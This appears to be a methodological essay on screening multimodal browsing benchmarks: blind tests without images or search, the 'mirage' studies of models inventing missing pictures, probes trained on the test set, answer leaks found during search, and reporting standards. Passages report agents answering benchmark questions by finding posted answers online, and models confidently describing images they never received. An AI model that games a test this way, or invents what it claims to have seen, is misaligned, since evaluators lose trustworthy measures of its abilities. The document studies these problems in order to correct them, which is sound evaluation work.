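A question with an obscure picture does not test browsing if the model can answer it from memory or by guessing. Benchmark builders can find such questions by running strong models without search and without the picture. The results apply only to the models tested, and newer models will be able to answer more from memory, so screening has to continue after release.

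### The procedure

1. Choose several strong models from different developers, and keep at least one more aside.
2. Give each model the question and picture without search, then the question alone.
3. Repeat every run at least five times.
4. Compare how often each model answers each question correctly with the rate expected from guessing.
5. Remove, rewrite or label the questions that models answer too often.
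6. Screen the rewritten questions again, then test the finished set on the model kept aside.

The right response in step 5 depends on what the model needed to answer. If it needed only the question, the wording is at fault, and the builder should rewrite or remove the question. If it also needed the picture but no search, it recognised something in the picture, which takes vision but no browsing. The builder can label and keep such a question, and report its results separately.

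Repeats matter because a model may know an answer only some of the time. If it answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k runs reveal this at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 0.2, this is 20% with one run, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

Removing every question that any model answers correctly even once would be too strict when few answers are plausible. The group-photograph question described earlier has eight possible answers. If four models each guessed at random five times, at least one guess would be correct 93% of the time. It is safer to remove a question only when the same model answers it correctly in at least three of five runs, which random guessing among eight answers would rarely achieve.

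### The 239 tasks in MMSearch-Plus

Tao and colleagues screened their questions while writing them. Annotators chose subjects outside their own knowledge and tried the questions on at least two closed models, then changed or dropped any that a model could answer without searching.

Even so, the models they later tested could answer 72 of the 311 finished tasks without search. Removing these left a subset of 239. o3 solved 47 of the 72, Gemini 2.5 Pro 33 and GPT-5 32, with some overlap. A builder who screened only with o3 would have kept the other 25, including at least six that only GPT-5 solved.

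The table shows how many tasks o3 solved in each group. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| o3's tools | All 311 tasks | The 239 kept | The 72 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Text search | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| Text and image search | 112 | 65 | 47 |
| The same, with marked regions | 117 | 72 | 45 |

On the 239 tasks, o3 scored 31.4% with text search and 27.3% with all tools, or 30.1% when it could also use the marked regions. Tao and colleagues conclude that models still struggle to use image search well. The gap between 31.4% and 27.3% is about ten tasks, so chance may explain part of it. Still, the scores suggest that memory wasn't masking a large benefit from image search.

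The removed tasks show why one screening run isn't enough. o3 answered 47 of them without tools but only 40 with text search. Either searching led it away from answers it had memorized, or some of the 47 were lucky guesses it couldn't repeat.

### Why filter models score zero

Every model that Tao and colleagues tested scores 0.0% without search on the 239 tasks. They had removed every task that those models solved without search, so the score isn't a finding about the tasks.

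If a model were run again on the questions left after screening, it would probably score above zero. Suppose that, without aids, a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and no chance on the other 200. One screening run removes the questions it answers correctly, 30 on average, so its recorded score on the remaining 270 is zero. In a second run, it would answer about 21 of those correctly, or 7.8%. Five screening runs would leave about 17 of the 100 questions it can sometimes answer, and it would then score about 2% in a fresh run.

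Filtering also makes comparisons between models unfair. It removes every question that a filter model could answer from memory, but leaves in those that only a newer model can. The remaining questions therefore reflect the filter models' particular gaps in knowledge as well as real difficulty. This is why one model is kept out of the filtering, since its no-search score is a fairer estimate of how much a new model will know.

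Another approach is to keep all the questions and adjust each model's score for what it knew:

(score with tools − score without tools) / (100 − score without tools)

With the MMSearch-Plus scores from Guo, Zhu and colleagues, this formula gives 67% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 62% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Kimi has the highest total score of the three, but DeepSeek answered far fewer questions correctly without tools and gained more from using them. The formula is only approximate because it assumes that an agent with tools still answers correctly every question it got right without them, and o3's results on the removed tasks contradict this.

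### Blind tests and invented pictures

Researchers have long tested visual questions by hiding the image from the model. VQA, a 2015 dataset of questions about images, was published with scores for models that saw only the question. Its 2017 successor paired each question with two images that lead to different answers. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues describe how two teams filtered questions in 2024 by testing models without the images. The MMStar team excluded candidate questions that language models answered without the image, then chose the final set by hand. The MMMU-Pro team started from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, and removed the questions that text-only models could answer.

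The wording of the prompt affects the results of such a test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without supplying any. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing pictures, on average in more than 60% of cases. When the prompt included extra instructions like those common in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these invented pictures mirages.

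Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when they received no images. GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five.

Telling a model to give its best guess stops refusals, but the question-only test may then miss questions that the model would have answered if it had assumed a picture was there. A builder should run the test with and without this instruction and flag any question the model gets right in either run.

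Mirages also weaken the evidence in agent logs. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between descriptions of invented pictures and descriptions of real ones, so a fluent description in a log is poor evidence that the agent looked at the picture.

*Mirage* gives no results for browsing benchmarks, and most of its test questions are multiple-choice, which makes them easier to answer without a picture. When Wu, Gao and Yang blanked the pictures in MMSearch-Plus, models lost nearly all their correct answers, so inventing a picture probably doesn't help much there.

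Removing the flagged questions may not solve the problem either. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of two open models' internal activity, suggests that mirages come in two forms, one where the model answers from patterns in the text and another where it behaves as though it had an image that isn't there. Cleaning up the wording may reduce only the text-based form.

#### How much a filter can remove by chance

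Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers without the picture. They applied it to three benchmarks with three models, and it left 23% to 26% of the questions. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

Lucky guesses could account for much of that loss. On a benchmark with five answer options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be correct on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, even if every question required the picture.

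The filter also lowers scores on the remaining questions. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. This can happen because the filter removes the questions on which the model's default answer is right, so a model that falls back on its default is usually wrong on the rest. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the new scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that were not used in the filtering.

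Open-ended answers make lucky guesses less likely, so such a filter should remove fewer good questions from a browsing benchmark. The warning about outside models still applies.

### Training a probe on the test set

A blind test measures only what a model can answer now, not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the questions, such as one answer being correct more often than the others. In CV-Bench, a benchmark about objects in images, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that ask about their depth. A model trained on similar questions could learn to choose the books without looking at the image.

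Brown and colleagues look for such patterns by training a text-only model, the probe, on the benchmark itself:

1. Split the questions at random into k groups, usually five.
2. Train the probe on the questions, answer options and correct answers in all groups but one.
3. Test it on the group left out.
4. Repeat until every group has been left out once.

Each question x gets a bias score s(x), the probability that the probe assigns to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, s(x) measures how close the probe's answer is to the correct one. The average over all questions estimates how well a model could do without images after learning the benchmark's patterns. Subtracting the model's score from before this training separates the effect of these patterns from the model's prior knowledge.

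| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the probe and calculated its gains from unrounded scores. Its large gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench came from the other questions alone, without any images. Running the probe on VSI-Bench, whose questions about rooms in videos follow templates, took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

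Builders also need the ordinary blind test, as MMMU shows. Training the probe on MMMU didn't help, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. Those answers come mostly from knowledge, which this method isn't designed to find.

#### Pruning

Let B be the number of questions the builder is willing to lose, b the number to remove at a time, and τ the highest acceptable bias score. The pruning algorithm repeats three steps:

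1. Calculate s(x) for every remaining question.
2. Stop if the highest score is at or below τ, or if B questions are gone.
3. Remove the b questions with the highest scores, or fewer if that would exceed B.

Recalculating after each batch matters because removing questions changes the patterns in the rest. If a builder removes many questions whose answer is "2", for example, "3" may become the best guess.

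Brown and colleagues got their strongest result with hand-written filters for each question type, which removed 54% of VSI-Bench. A model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0% without images, down from 44.7%, while its score with images fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap between the two scores therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points.

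The automated algorithm widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points when it removed questions within each question type. A version that removed 1,000 questions without separating the types did little better than random removal. Any pruning changes the scores, so builders should always compare their results with random removal.

#### Open questions with unique answers

The method carries over poorly to most browsing benchmarks. MMSearch-Plus has 306 different answers across 311 tasks, so if a probe is trained on four-fifths of the tasks, the answers to the remaining fifth will rarely appear in its training data. The probe would also have only about 250 questions to train on, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. Brown and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

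A probe could still help in some cases. The 975 Level 1 questions in InterLV-Search ask about details such as colours, counts and materials, so a probe might learn that one colour is a good guess. For other benchmarks, the builder could write plausible wrong answers and test whether a probe learns to pick the right one. This would show, for instance, if the answer is usually the most famous person in the group. But the wrong answers may contain patterns of their own, so the builder would need to check a high score by hand.

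Related questions must stay in the same group. In BrowseComp-VL, each text question became two picture questions with the same answer. If one is in the training groups and the other is in the test group, the probe can copy the answer. On VSI-Bench, keeping questions about the same scene together lowered a simpler probe's score from 43.0% to 38.8%.

### When the question becomes unnecessary

Removing questions that can be answered from the text alone may still leave questions that can be answered from the picture alone. In *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept each picture and its answer options but replaced the question with one from another item. Then they kept the question and replaced the picture. They took a majority vote among three models to reduce the influence of any single one.

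On MMBench, models given the wrong question beat random guessing by 41 points. One example shows two animals and offers "symbiotic" among the options, so a model can choose it without knowing the question. MMStar and MMMU-Pro also had this bias towards the picture, although their builders had removed questions that could be answered from the text alone. Only four of the 23 benchmarks appeared to need both the picture and the question overall, and some of those four had categories that didn't.

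Open-ended questions are harder to answer from the picture alone because there are no options to match with it. An agent that receives only a concert photograph has no reason to answer with a performance time. The risk is greater for questions such as "Which city is this?", which a model could guess from the picture. Answering still takes vision, so such guesses matter mainly if the builder claims that agents must combine the picture with a detailed question.

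Replacing the picture with a different one is also a useful alternative to blanking it. Madaan and colleagues argue that blank images are unlike a model's normal inputs and may cause unpredictable behaviour. A swapped picture is a normal input, and an agent that still gives the original answer can't have got it from the right picture. One way to prevent agents from answering without the right picture is to ask the same question about several pictures with different answers, as the second version of VQA did.

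### How questions decay after release

Newer models know more, so they may be able to answer questions that earlier models failed. BrowseComp (2025) reports a check that the models of the day failed on its questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 could later answer 44.5% of them without tools in at least one of four attempts, and that the lowest figure among the six models tested was 20.4%. These models may have learned the facts from ordinary web pages or seen the questions themselves, and the scores don't show which.

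Memory can still affect an agent that uses search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that more than half of agents' queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. In another test, agents searched a fixed collection with every document supporting the answer removed, and their average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any tools. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe. The score may also have fallen because agents dropped guesses they found no support for, which is reasonable. Still, the test shows that agents could have given some of the answers they find by searching before they started.

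Search engines also index more pictures over time, so builders should repeat the image checks too.

#### Answers posted online

A benchmark decays most directly when someone posts its questions and answers online and an agent finds them. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks on six sets of medical questions. They searched the logs for suspicious web addresses and long passages copied from the question, and had a judge model decide whether a page revealed the answer. Measured against human labels on one benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the leaks and raised no false alarms.

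The agent found a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) on MedMCQA, a widely copied set of exam questions, and for 23 of 2,450 (1%) on the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct in 19% of cases just before it found such a page and in 79% just after.

The effect on total scores is smaller. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from a difficult exam called HLE. This appears to be the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions where the search returned no suspicious addresses (20.8%). But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest may come from differences between the two groups of questions.

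Frequent leaks don't always raise the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another exam set. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could answer nearly all of them from memory.

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for a similar reason. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic flagged 11 questions that agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to its system card, five of 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

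These figures come from text benchmarks, so they don't show how often agents find posted answers to questions with images. But the answers to any public benchmark can leak in the same way.

### Live web, frozen collections, private questions and refreshes

| Set-up | Main benefit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | Closest to real use | Pages change, engines index more pictures, and people post answers |
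| Frozen collection | Every agent searches the same material | Models remember answers, and the collection may omit text routes |
| Private questions | Outsiders can't post the questions or train on them | Models may know the source pages, and engines may index the pictures |
| Regular refreshes | Models haven't yet learned the facts | Scores from different versions aren't directly comparable |

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five ways in which information about a question's answer can reach a model. The model may train on the question itself, on the source used to write it, on later reports of the outcome, or on many questions of the same pattern, or it may find the answer during the test. Keeping the questions private prevents only the first. A private question about the Sapporo Beer Museum would still be easy for a model that had trained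 on the museum's Wikipedia article.

Angulo and colleagues point out that whether an agent finds the answer during a test depends on the run. Two agents may face the same questions on the same day, and only one may open the page with the answers. The builder can't rule this out in advance, so whoever runs the benchmark has to check the logs.

A frozen collection makes runs repeatable, and a builder can keep known leaks out of it. For a benchmark with pictures, it must also include a fixed image index, as the offline part of InterLV-Search does. Otherwise the image search results will keep changing even though the pages don't.

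Refreshing the questions is the most direct way to stop models from answering from memory. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The benchmark leaves out famous events because models may learn them quickly through later training. Without tools, every model tested scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, though people solved about the same share of both (30% and 31%). The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 last on BrowseComp but sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*.

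*BrowseComp-V³* favors facts that don't change, so that the reference answers stay correct, but models are most likely to know old and stable facts. *LiveBrowseComp* offers a good compromise. It uses facts that are recent but settled, such as the result of a match, and excludes figures that keep changing, such as a film's total box office.

The protection is temporary, because a later model may train on pages from those 90 days. Tao and colleagues have promised regular refreshes for the same reason. At each refresh, at least one unchanged agent should run on both the old and the new questions. If that agent scores 10 points lower on the new version, a similar drop for another agent is probably due to the change in questions.

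I suggest that most benchmark builders focus on a public question set for development and a small private set about recent facts, and that they replace the private set every few months.

### What a score report should state

Many published scores lack the information needed to interpret them. When Angulo and colleagues had outside coders examine evaluation documents, only 13% of the documents reported the agent's or model's budget. That figure is rough because the coders often disagreed about which items applied. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an entry, which is better than leaving readers to assume that somebody checked.

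For a multimodal browsing benchmark, a report should include the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Questions | The version and exact subset. *VSearcher*, for example, covers only 122 of MM-BrowseComp's 224 questions |
| Date | When the runs took place, and the model's training cutoff if known |
| Search engine | The services for text and image search, any blocked sites, and whether the agent searched the live web or saved results |
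| Tools | Every tool, whether the model could see returned images, and which model wrote any summaries |
| Budget | Limits on rounds, tool calls, results per search, page length and retries |
| Scoring | The judge model, the number of runs and the variation between them |
| Baselines | The same model's scores with the question alone, with the picture but no search, and with page text but no pictures |
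| Screening | Which models filtered the questions, and whether the tested model was one of them |
| Leaks | How somebody checked the logs for posted answers, how many they found, and the score without them |
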